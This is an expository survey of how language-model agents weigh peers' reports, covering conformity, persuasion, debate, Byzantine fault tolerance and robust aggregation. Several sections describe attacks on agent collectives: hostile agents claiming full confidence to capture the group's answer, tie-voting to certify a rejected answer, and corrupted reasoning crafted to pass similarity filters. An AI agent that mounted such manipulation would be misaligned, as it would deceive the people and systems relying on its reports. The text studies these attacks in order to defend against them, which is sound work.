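Choosing one agent worked so well partly because the agents differed so much in accuracy. With 20 labels, an agent's measured accuracy has a standard error of about ten percentage points. That is usually precise enough to distinguish a Qwen agent at 80% from a Llama agent at 45%, and any of the four Qwen agents was a good choice. It isn't precise enough to find the best of several agents whose accuracies are within a few points of each other, but choosing the wrong one of those lowers accuracy only slightly.

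## How language models respond to reports from other agents

Many systems have no formula for weighing reports and leave the weighing to the language model that reads them. In experiments that control what a model reads, most models respond strongly to the number of reports and to how convincing each one sounds. They often make little use of the reporting agent's past record unless the prompt or their training emphasizes it.

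### A test case

Suppose a software change has a flaw in one of four functions, A to D, and four agents report where it is. With four options and errors spread evenly, the factor for each report is 3 × r/(1 − r), as Ai and colleagues derived. If the agents are independent and the four functions start out equally likely, the odds rule gives these results:

| Answer | Reports in favour | Combined factor | Probability |
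|---|---|---|---|
| A | One agent that is right 90% of the time, in one line | 27 | 67.5% |
| B | Two agents that are right 50% of the time, in one line each | 9 | 22.5% |
| C | One agent that is right 50% of the time, with a long, fluent explanation | 3 | 7.5% |
| D | None | 1 | 2.5% |

A lead agent may adopt an answer because a reliable peer gives it (*deference*), because more agents give it (*conformity*), or because the argument for it is fluent (*persuasion*). In ordinary groups, all three often lead to the same answer, so a model that only counts how many agents give each answer can appear to weigh evidence well.

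If the lead agent can check the explanation for C, it may learn something that no track record would reveal. The danger is that the model accepts the explanation without being able to tell whether it is valid.

### Following the majority

An agent that changes its answer after reading other answers might have changed it anyway. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 4,900 exam questions to five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o and studied 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. When each copy was asked to reconsider without seeing the others' answers, 37% of the answers changed. Of the answers that stayed the same, 29% changed to a peer's answer once the copy saw what the others had chosen. Of those switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

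In a further test, Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o invented answers from four peers. GPT-4o was right 6% of the time when no peer was correct, 14% when one was, 61% when two were and 89% when three were. Relying on how many peers give an answer is suitable when the peers are independent and equally reliable, but not when they are copies of one model.

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) gave four small open models the answers of six simulated peers. In the baseline, where three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, the models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. The models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers when all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, but corrected only 51.5% of their wrong ones when all six agreed on the right answer.

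By the odds rule, six independent peers who agree should overrule almost any single agent, so giving way to them isn't a mistake in itself. Worryingly, though, the models gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. An agent usually has better grounds for its answer when it is right, so it should be harder to persuade. This may be partly because the questions a model first gets wrong are harder, and the peers gave no reasons that could have helped. When the peers all gave the same wrong answer, Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18% of its right answers and Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 96%.

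The GPT-4o copies did better than this. When at least one peer had the right answer, they switched from wrong to right in 33% of cases, compared with 24% for switches from right to wrong. Hao and colleagues adjusted these rates for how many peers supported the first answer. But in about half of the cases where a copy gave a wrong answer and kept it when reconsidering alone, no peer had the right answer either.

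### Arguments, records and labels

To measure persuasion, Hao and colleagues kept a wrong answer fixed and varied how a single peer presented it. They selected questions on which GPT-4o seemed likely to be persuaded, so their persuasion rates are higher than one should expect in ordinary use.

| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o accepted it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted it | Qwen3-Plus accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
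| The wrong answer alone | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
| The answer and general text that doesn't solve the question | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| The answer and a plausible false argument | 87% | 37% | 54% |

False arguments were the most persuasive to all three models. GPT-4o was also persuaded by text that only looked like reasoning, while the same text made DeepSeek more sceptical. The arguments were longer than the bare answers, which may have contributed to their effect. In one transcript from *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, several peers gave the correct answer in a sentence each, while one wrote five sentences claiming there was too little information to decide. The representative agent agreed with the longer message and repeated its wording.

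Models respond to a peer's track record when the prompt states it. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) showed three small open models a message from a peer who disagreed with them. They described the peer as a professor or a member of the public, with a strong or poor record on similar questions. They then measured the log-odds that the model would choose the peer's answer over its own earlier one. Changing the record from poor to strong raised the log-odds by 0.56, 0.88 and 1.91 in the three models. Changing the peer from a member of the public to a professor raised them by only 0.08, 0.01 and 0.79.

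The odds rule adds reports on the same logarithmic scale, so it can serve as a rough standard. The descriptions gave no percentages, but if "strong" means right 90% of the time and "poor" means 60%, the shift should be log 9 − log 1.5, or 1.79. One model came close to that, and the other two moved less than half as far.

Teams can fail to defer to their expert even when they know who it is. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams that were told which member was the expert still fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of that member's performance. The members looked for a compromise between their views, and the shortfall grew with the size of the team. Compromising also gave the teams some protection against a member that tried to mislead them.

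Other labels push models away from the odds rule. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 open-weight models with seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Without labels, the models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time. The rate was 16.4% when the peers were labeled as members of the model's own family and 6.9% when they were labeled as GPT models, though only the drop to 6.9% was statistically significant. An agent that took independence into account would instead give more weight to peers from another family, since they are, if anything, a little less likely to share its mistakes. Even a meaningless division into blue and green groups lowered the rate to 4.2% for peers in the other group.

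Distrusting outsiders helped in this experiment because the peers were always wrong, but the same distrust would lead models to disregard outsiders' correct reports. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, the unlabelled rate fell to 6.7% and most of the effect of the labels disappeared.

### Epistemic Context Learning

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, tested whether models use a peer's past answers without a summary of them. They gave small models two peers, one of which had been right on all five earlier questions and the other wrong on all five. They trained the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They then reversed the peers' roles, so that the peer with the perfect record gave a wrong answer and the other gave the right one.

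When Qwen 2.5-3B could read the peers' reasoning on mathematics problems, its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. A model that relied on the record would have followed the wrong peer and lost most of its accuracy, so Qwen had evidently evaluated the messages and made little use of the record. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7%, below the 64.9% it reached after training without any peers.

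Zhou and colleagues' remedy separates the two judgements:

1. The model reads only the record of earlier questions and answers, and writes a summary of how reliable each peer has been. It can't yet see the current question, so a persuasive current answer can't influence the summary.
2. The summary replaces the record. The model now reads the current question and the peers' answers, and gives its own.

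In training, the model gets one reward for naming the most reliable peer at the end of the first step and another for a correct final answer. On the mathematics problems, the single-step method scored 86.5% with the peers' reasoning visible. Two steps with only the final reward scored 94.6%, and two steps with both rewards scored 100%. Adding the naming reward to the single-step method lowered its accuracy from 73.0% to 62.2% when only the peers' answers were visible, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers instead of the record.

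Harder tests used four peers. In one version, one peer argued for the right answer and three argued for wrong ones, all confidently. Larger models used the two steps without training. On 90 questions from the MMLU-Pro exam, Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.9% with the method and 87.8% when it read only the current messages. Training raised the small Qwen 3-4B's score from 78.9% to 90.0%, above the 81.1% scored by a much larger Qwen model without access to the record. The gains were smaller and less consistent when the peers were honest but differed in ability. Gemini models gained little there, probably because the strongest peer was also Gemini 3 Flash and had little information to add.

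Zhou and colleagues checked whether models could name their most reliable peer from a record of each peer's past answers. The record did not show which answers were right, so a model had to grade them itself. The larger models they checked named the most reliable peer in 85% to 100% of cases. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the two small Qwen models did so in only 40% to 52.5% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. Grading is hardest on subjects a model knows little about, which is where it most needs a reliable peer.

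The contrast between the peers was also unusually sharp. After five questions, an agent that is right 90% of the time will have a better record than one that is right 70% of the time in only about 66% of cases. They will be tied in 24%, and the weaker agent will be ahead in the remaining 10%.

Using the record lowers accuracy when a trusted peer errs. With the roles reversed, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 97.8% to 66.7% when it saw only answers. Under the odds rule this loss is acceptable, since a peer with a perfect record will seldom be wrong. The failure was more serious when every peer was wrong. In that case, Gemini 3 Flash scored 35.0% on 40 GPQA questions with the method and 72.5% without it, compared with 90.0% when it worked alone. Its score with the method rose to 55.0% when it first worked out its own answer, which was then included among the reports.

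### Acting on what is known about a peer

An agent that can estimate reliability perfectly must still decide whether to accept a report, check it or do the work itself. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios, whose stated probabilities and costs determine the best choice at each of three stages. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios, and the other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

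A model can react to evidence in the right direction and still choose badly. In one scenario, an agent should keep a partner's basic contract after a success and switch to one with performance incentives after a failure. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the incentive contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. They were right to become more cautious after a failure, but they paid for too much protection in both cases.

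Models also misjudged the value of information. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test of a partner in 29 of the 32 scenarios where no test was worth its price. Six of the seven models bought one such test, which cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Yet Sonnet 5 chose the cheaper way of dividing the work in 14 of the 15 scenarios where a slightly more expensive one would have shown which partner was reliable.

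Chu and Huang then gave the models the exact probabilities in some of the scenarios. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight and made five new ones. So an accurate reliability estimate in the prompt doesn't guarantee a good decision. Where the costs are known, it would be safer for a program to calculate the decision too.

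Remembering useful peers has the same limitation. In Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026), *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, six agents each received one passage, and only two of the passages contained evidence for the answer. A program chose whose answer each agent would read next. It used reference answers to learn which choices had helped, and in one condition it kept what it had learned for a second set of questions.

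With this memory, agents more often consulted another agent that held evidence, by 4.9 percentage points with one model and 4.1 with another. Scores for the final answers, based on how many words they shared with the reference, changed by −1.3 points (95% interval about −3.2 to +0.6) and +0.2 points (about −0.6 to +1.0). Better choices of whom to consult therefore didn't produce a large gain, though a small one is possible. The agent reading the other's answer still has to recognise that it is better than its own, and here it saw only the answer, without the passage behind it.

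### Voting before and after discussion

In a multi-agent debate, each agent answers alone, then reads the others' answers and reasoning and answers again, usually for several rounds, before the group votes. *Debate or Vote* compared this with a vote on the first answers. Five copies of a model took seven tests, and in the debates each copy read all the others' answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
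|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote before any discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Qwen's result depends heavily on the arithmetic test, where the first vote scored 99% and the vote after two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six tests, both votes scored about 73%. Debate still beat a single agent in most cases, which explains why studies that compare it only with a single agent report a benefit.

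*Debate or Vote* also gives a mathematical explanation. It represents an agent's belief as a count for each answer and adds one to the count whenever a peer gives that answer. Suppose an agent starts with six counts for the right answer and four for wrong ones, then reads answers from four peers who are each right with probability 60%. On average, 2.4 of them are right, so the agent's expected belief in the right answer is 8.4/14, which is still 60%. Individual agents' beliefs move up or down, but the average doesn't change. A majority vote by five independent agents who are each right 60% of the time is right 68% of the time. The proof assumes that agents count their peers' answers without judging the arguments.

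Discussion makes the agents less independent. Batra and colleagues ran debates among three copies of a model and compared them with three copies that reconsidered the same questions alone for as many rounds. After twelve rounds on questions where the copies had first disagreed, the debating copies had an effective number of votes of 1.02 to 1.07, depending on the model, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for the copies that worked alone. In three-round debates, the majority was about one percentage point more accurate than the first vote for two models, with no clear gain for the third. But all three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than when they reconsidered alone.

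When a group split two to one and later became unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. Unanimity after discussion can therefore seriously mislead a lead agent that never saw the first answers. If three independent agents are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, an answer given by two of the three is 70% likely to be correct, and an answer given by all three is 93% likely to be correct. If the third agent first disagreed and then merely joined the other two, the probability is still 70%.

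When an agent joins others in an answer, its written explanation may not add much. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were about to change their answers and made them answer before writing any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of the changes in debate were already decided at that point, compared with 22% of the changes that agents made alone.

Discussion can also make agents less accurate. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) cites an experiment by Wynn and colleagues in which accuracy fell over successive rounds because agents gave up correct answers under peer pressure. This happened even when strong models outnumbered weak ones.

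### When a correct argument wins

Discussion helps most when an answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. Suppose three independent agents each find a subtle flaw 40% of the time. A majority finds it in 35% of cases, but at least one agent does in 78%. If the agents always accepted a correct argument and never a false one, discussion would raise the group's accuracy from 35% to 78%. Discussion would not produce this gain if false arguments were just as convincing.

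In Zhou and colleagues' study, a trained Qwen 3-4B answered GPQA questions after seeing reports from honest peers, one of them much stronger than the rest. It scored 42.5% when it saw only the peers' answers and 82.5% when it also saw their reasoning. It scored 55.0% alone, so it evidently recognised good arguments that it couldn't have produced. When three of the four peers wrote fluent arguments for wrong answers, seeing the reasoning raised its score less, from 47.5% to 62.5%.

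Equally capable agents have less to gain from discussion. Hao and colleagues tested five copies of GPT-4o. On the questions where the copies disagreed, individual accuracy was 42.2% after each copy reconsidered alone and 45.9% after it read the others' reasoning. But the majority vote was correct on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions in both cases, up from 76.22% for the first answers. Compared with reconsidering alone, discussion corrected the majority answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, and it used 57% more tokens (the units of text a model processes).

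### Voting and consensus protocols

Groups of agents that discuss a question need a rule for when to stop. Agents using a voting protocol talk for a set time and then choose among the proposed answers. Agents using a consensus protocol keep revising one answer until enough of them accept it. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker et al., 2025) compared seven such rules in groups of three agents built on Llama 3 8B.

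Groups that decided by consensus did better than groups that voted on all three tests of knowledge, by 1.3 to 4.9 percentage points on average. Voting did better on the reasoning tests, by 26.4 points on murder mysteries, 13.1 on reading comprehension and 0.2 on multi-step questions. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus makes agents recheck facts, while voting preserves several lines of reasoning. The amount of discussion may also matter, because consensus groups stopped after 1.4 rounds on average and voting groups after 3.4.

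In a separate test on the multi-step questions, accuracy tended to rise with more agents and fall slightly with more discussion rounds before the vote. Results improved by up to 3.3% when every agent had to draft an answer before reading the others. A lead agent that saves its reviewers' first answers can still apply the odds rule to them after discussion has led everyone to agree.

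## Byzantine faults: tolerating agents that may fail in any way

The methods so far describe a source by how often it is right, which offers little protection against a source that lies only when it matters. Byzantine fault tolerance needs no estimates of reliability. Researchers assume only that at most f of the n agents are faulty, without knowing which, and work out what the others can still achieve whatever the faulty ones do.

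### Crashes, mistakes and Byzantine faults

Suppose the four code reviewers send their findings to one another as well as to the lead agent. If a reviewer crashes, it stops sending messages, and the others can notice. If it makes an honest mistake, it sends the same wrong answer to everyone. A Byzantine reviewer may fail in either of these ways or any other, including by telling one reviewer that the change is safe and another that it isn't.

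Agents are hardest to handle when they can send contradictory messages to different neighbours. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries Using Only Local Information*, call only these agents "Byzantine". They call an agent "malicious" if it may lie but has to tell all its neighbours the same thing. Papers on language models use "Byzantine" more loosely, sometimes for honest agents that run on a weaker model.

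An agent can contradict itself without bad intent. A language model's output varies at random, so two colleagues who ask the same agent the same question may get opposite answers. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives a similar example from hardware: two processors that read a clock while it is advancing can get different times, even though the clock is working correctly.

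### Three generals and one traitor

Lamport and colleagues tell the problem as a story about generals who surround an enemy city and can communicate only by messenger. (In a later note on the paper, Lamport explains that a good story had won another problem in computer science more attention than it deserved.) A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution has to meet two conditions:

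- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

With one commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor makes this impossible. Compare two situations:

| Message | Lieutenant 2 is the traitor | The commander is the traitor |
|---|---|---|
| Commander to Lieutenant 1 | "Attack" | "Attack" |
| Commander to Lieutenant 2 | "Attack" | "Retreat" |
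| Lieutenant 2 to Lieutenant 1 | "He said retreat" | "He said retreat" |

Lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages in both situations, so it has to act the same way in both. In the first, the commander is loyal, so the second condition requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. It must therefore also attack in the second situation, where Lieutenant 2 is loyal and has received an order to retreat. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the commander's order, whatever Lieutenant 1 tells it. One loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats, which breaks the first condition. Sending more messages doesn't help, because the traitor can keep its lies consistent.

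### Why one traitor requires four agents

Adding a third lieutenant makes the problem solvable. The commander sends the order, each lieutenant tells the other two what it received, and each then follows the majority of the three values it holds.

If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant receives the true order from both the commander and the other loyal lieutenant, and at most one false order, so the majority is correct. If the commander is the traitor, the commander might send "attack" to two lieutenants and "retreat" to the third. The lieutenants honestly share the orders they received, so each has two attacks and one retreat, and they all attack. When there is no majority, they all follow a default order, such as retreating, so they still agree.

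In general, n agents can tolerate f Byzantine ones only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

Two traitors therefore require seven agents, and three require ten. The proof reduces larger groups to the case of three generals. Suppose some method let six agents tolerate two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the part of two agents. A single traitor would control only two of the six, so the method would let three generals tolerate one traitor, which is impossible.

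Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) had already proved the bound in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. Before that, Lamport recalls, people generally assumed that three processors were enough to tolerate one faulty processor. Lamport and colleagues show that the bound also holds for approximate agreement, so getting the loyal generals to attack within ten minutes of one another still requires more than two-thirds of all the generals to be loyal.

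The method for larger groups repeats the exchange, with lieutenants relaying the reports they received from one another. One order takes 9 messages among four agents, 156 among seven and 3,609 among ten.

A lead agent that collects every report and decides alone avoids this problem, because it doesn't have to agree with anyone. If the honest sources all give it the same answer, they only need to be a majority. But the whole group then depends on the lead agent.

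### Signed messages

The traitor in the three-general case succeeds because Lieutenant 1 can't check what the commander told Lieutenant 2. Unforgeable signatures solve this problem. A treacherous lieutenant can't fake a loyal commander's order to retreat. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants show them to each other, see that the commander is a traitor, and follow a rule fixed in advance, such as to retreat.

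With signed messages, the loyal lieutenants can agree on a commander's order no matter how many traitors there are. If the group then votes, its honest members must still outnumber the faulty ones, so tolerating f faulty agents takes 2f + 1 agents in total. Lamport's note on the 1980 paper gives the same figure for systems with signatures.

According to the note, the original signatures had to withstand only random faults, so they could be much simpler than real digital signatures. Agents that may face an attacker need real digital signatures. Because a signature covers an exact text, an agent that summarises another agent's report has to attach the signed original so the next reader can check whether the summary is faithful.

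### Agreement on a wrong answer

Neither condition requires the order to be a good one. If a loyal commander is mistaken, the second condition requires every loyal lieutenant to follow the mistaken order. Similarly, Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty sensor may supply a meaningless value, and their method can guarantee only that all the processors use the same value. They recommend using several sensors for any important input.

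Consulting several sources helps less than one might expect when some are hostile. Suppose seven reviewers exchange votes in this way, two of them traitors, the most the bound allows. The five honest reviewers err independently, and each is right 70% of the time. Their majority alone would be right 84% of the time. If the two traitors always vote for the wrong answer, the group is right only when at least four of the five honest reviewers are, which happens 53% of the time. A single honest reviewer would do better. The protocol has still met its guarantee, since every honest reviewer holds the same seven votes and reaches the same verdict. The result could be worse if the honest reviewers tend to fail together.

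Lamport and colleagues note that a few traitors can swing a vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and that neither decision could then be called bad. The second point is reasonable for a choice between two battle plans, but on a question of fact, one of the two answers is wrong.

A signed record of the vote doesn't change this. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, built a protocol that issues a certificate when enough agents sign the same result, and found a way to attack it. Suppose five of eight honest agents judge the evidence for a claim insufficient and three vote "support". Two hostile agents can then tie the vote by also choosing "support", which the protocol's published tie-breaking rule favours. The protocol then issues a valid certificate for the answer that most honest agents rejected. A four-line code change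 prevents the protocol from certifying ties.

### When language models try to agree

The bound implies that a suitable method exists, but a group of language models won't necessarily find it by talking. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50 that one of them had proposed at the start. The agents had no reason to prefer any number. Even without a hostile agent, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of the two models succeeded in 75.4% of runs when the prompt didn't mention hostile agents and in 59.1% when it mentioned that there might be some. Groups that did include hostile agents mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a bad value.

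In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026), 15 honest agents played a similar game against varying numbers of hostile ones. The bound allows for up to seven hostile agents, but with only two, the honest agents agreed in zero to eight out of ten runs, depending on the temperature. When a program removed the two highest and two lowest numbers from what the agents saw, the honest agents agreed in all ten runs at every temperature.

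The hostile agents in that experiment pushed toward the ends of the range, where such a filter works best. Both studies also used small open models, and stronger models may agree more readily. Even so, a designer who needs the guarantee should have ordinary code run the protocol and use the language model only to produce the reports.

### The median and the trimmed mean

The *trimmed mean* discards the f highest and f lowest reports and averages the rest. The *median* is the middle report, or the average of the middle two. Suppose five honest agents estimate that a job will take 46, 49, 50, 52 and 53 seconds. The table shows what happens as hostile agents join them and report 1,000, with f set to the number of hostile agents.

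| Hostile agents | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 208 | 51 | 51 |
| 2 | 321 | 52 | 51.7 |
| 4 | 472 | 53 | 53 |
| 5 | 525 | 526.5 | nothing left to average |
| 6 | 568 | 1,000 | nothing left to average |

One hostile agent can ruin the mean, but four out of nine barely move the median or the trimmed mean. Trimming discards the f highest and f lowest reports, where f is the maximum number of hostile agents. If a false report higher than every honest one survived, the f reports discarded above it would also be false, which would require f + 1 hostile agents. The same argument applies to low reports, so every surviving report lies between the lowest and highest honest ones.

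Both methods, like any rule that uses only the numbers, fail when half the reports are hostile. If five agents report about 50 and five report 1,000, there is no way to tell from the numbers alone which five are honest, so a rule that chose 50 would be wrong whenever the honest agents had reported 1,000.

A liar gains nothing by exaggerating. If the two hostile agents in the third row had reported 53 instead of 1,000, the median would still be 52. They can move the median further when the honest agents disagree more. With honest estimates of 20, 35, 50, 80 and 110, two hostile reports of 1,000 would move the median from 50 to 80.

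The trimmed mean also requires a limit on the number of hostile agents. If the program trims one report from each end but two agents lie, one report of 1,000 remains and the average is 241. Trimming too many reports is usually safer than trimming too few. Anand and Pappas trimmed six from each end when there were at most four hostile agents, and the honest agents still agreed every time.

A rule's *breakdown point* is the share of false reports at which it can give an arbitrarily bad answer. The median's breakdown point is one half, but a high breakdown point doesn't make a rule accurate. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) gives an example without any attackers, in which a lopsided distribution has a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. Job times are often lopsided in this way because a few jobs take very long, so a lead agent that plans around the median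 would set aside too little time overall.

### The geometric median

Some reports contain several numbers, such as a score for each of five qualities. An agent can combine these reports by taking the median of each number separately, which *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) defines as the coordinate-wise median. The resulting numbers may not make sense together. For example, if three agents each want to spend the entire budget on a different one of three tasks, the median for every task is zero.

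The *geometric median* treats each report as a point in space and picks the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. In the budget example, it gives each task a third. For single numbers it is the same as the ordinary median, so the last two rows of the table apply to it too. Its breakdown point is also one half, according to *Distributed Robust Learning* (2014).

A result in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) shows how the protection weakens before that point. Take the average of the honest reports, and measure how far the honest reports lie from it on average. The geometric median is never further from the honest average than this spread multiplied by

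2 × (1 + f/(n − 2f))

Moving the answer away from the honest average brings it closer to the f hostile reports but takes it further from the n − f honest ones. The honest reports outnumber the hostile ones by n − 2f, and the bound loosens as that margin shrinks. With 15 reports, the factor rises from 2.7 with three hostile agents to 6 with six and 16 with seven.

Honest agents' free-text answers can vary too much for this kind of protection to work. Programs compare texts by turning each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning as a direction in space. Xu and colleagues found that one honest answer in ten pointed more than 57 degrees away from the centre of its group, while their filter accepted only answers within 37 degrees. They also designed attacks to evade the filter by keeping the honest verdict but giving corrupted reasons for it, and 90% of these fell within the limit.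 A stricter output format reduced the spread of honest answers twentyfold, and the attacks then stood out. An aggregator that filters its agents' reports should therefore ask for short, structured answers.

### CP-WBFT: weighting by confidence

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol called CP-WBFT that weights messages by the sender's confidence. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, then switches to a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. Finally, the protocol picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

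The confidence can come from the agent's own statement or from a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether the answer is right. In one example, six agents answered a word problem with 18 and a seventh answered 6. The probe gave each of the first six agents a confidence of 0.005 and the seventh 0.656, so the correct answer, 6, won.

Zheng and colleagues report that in a fully connected group of seven with six Byzantine members, the probe raised the agents' average accuracy from 14% to 100%. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the six were honest agents on a weaker model rather than Byzantine in the original sense, and none of them falsified its confidence. The researchers also chose the ten questions in each test so that the stronger model would usually be right and the weaker one wrong. The experiment shows that a good probe can find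 the one competent agent in a group. The probe needs labelled answers for training and access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an online service usually don't give.

When agents state their own confidence, the rule is easy to exploit. An agent that claims a confidence of 1.0 outranks every less confident agent, and in a fully connected group they all adopt its answer in the first step.

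### DecentLLMs: a geometric median of scores

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which evaluator agents judge the answers of worker agents. The workers answer a question independently. Each evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts, and shares its scores through a protocol that prevents it from sending different scores to different evaluators. Every evaluator then computes the geometric median of the scores for each answer, and the answer with the highest result wins.

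On 100 exam questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times. Jo and Park compare this with scores of 64 and 50 for two schemes in which the group votes on whether to accept one leader's proposal. They got those scores by assuming that each scheme would accept an answer of a fixed, middling rank, without running the votes, so the comparison is little evidence of how DecentLLMs would do against an ordinary majority vote.

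Jo and Park tested resistance to hostile evaluators on one question by adding evaluators that gave full marks to a hostile worker's answer and zero to all the others. With eight honest evaluators, the system chose a correct answer until the seventh hostile one joined. Seven out of fifteen is less than half, so the geometric median's breakdown point can't explain the failure, although Jo and Park attribute it to that limit. The system more likely failed because the honest evaluators disagreed widely. With seven of fifteen evaluators hostile, the bound allows an error of up to 16 times the honest evaluators' spread.

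The honest evaluators also misjudged some answers. The winning answer was right and scored 88.2, but a wrong answer came fourth with 83.0, ahead of two right ones. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave that wrong answer its highest score. The hostile worker's answer was easy to recognise because it contained advertisements and altered numbers. A plausible wrong answer would have needed far less help from hostile evaluators to win.

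### Network robustness

The third system lets each agent judge its neighbours for itself and works in networks where agents exchange messages with only some of the others. Agents in such networks can fail to agree even when none of them is hostile. LeBlanc and colleagues describe nine agents in two groups, one of four and one of five. Each agent can talk to everyone in its own group but to at most two agents in the other. Suppose the first group holds the value 10 and the second holds 20, and each agent discards up to two values above its own and two below before averaging. Every agent then discards everything it hears from the other group, so the two groups never agree.

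LeBlanc and colleagues define a property that rules this out. A network is *r-robust* if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. The nine-agent network isn't 3-robust, because no agent in either group has three neighbours outside its own group.

Let F be the largest number of faulty neighbours that any non-faulty agent may have. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) states that this kind of filtering brings the non-faulty agents to a common value if the network is (2F + 1)-robust. A fully connected network of n agents is n/2-robust, rounded up, so it needs at least five agents to meet the condition when F = 1 and 13 when F = 3.

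### Self-Anchored Consensus

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the filter to text in a method called Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC).

1. Each agent answers the question and uses its own model to score that answer between 0 and 1 for correctness.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours, without the score.
3. It scores each neighbour's answer in the same way. The prompt tells the model to solve the problem itself before judging.
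4. Among the neighbours that scored lower than its own answer, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
5. The model reads its own answer and the remaining ones with their scores, and writes a new answer, which it scores again.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for a set number of rounds. Over six rounds, seven agents make 91 model calls, compared with seven for a plain vote.

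SAC requires the network to be (F + 1)-robust, a weaker condition than the one for numbers. This condition ensures that every agent has at least F + 1 neighbours, so at least one answer survives the filter. It also ensures that, after filtering, some agent's messages can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries, though that agent need not be honest.

The tests used F = 3, for which seven fully connected agents are the minimum. In most tests, four agents ran on a strong model, two ran on a weaker one, and the seventh was hostile. The hostile agent sent a weak model's answer to an unrelated question and claimed a confidence of 1.0. The HMMT-25 test had four strong agents and three hostile ones. The table shows the average accuracy of all seven agents in a fully connected network, before and after they communicated.

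| Test | Strong model | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| MATH, 100 questions | GPT-4o-mini | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 61.9% → 0.0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6-sol | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

The averages include the hostile agents, which are almost always wrong, so a group with one hostile agent can't score above 85.7%. After CP-WBFT, the honest agents answered only five of the 30 commonsense questions correctly, while after SAC their accuracy was about the same as at the start.

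CP-WBFT's collapse is strong evidence against trusting a sender's own confidence. The evidence for SAC is weaker. SAC's agents never read the confidence that the attacker falsified, so the only part of the attack they saw was an irrelevant answer. None of the hostile agents wrote a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, although such arguments had swayed GPT-4o and other models in the persuasion experiments described earlier.

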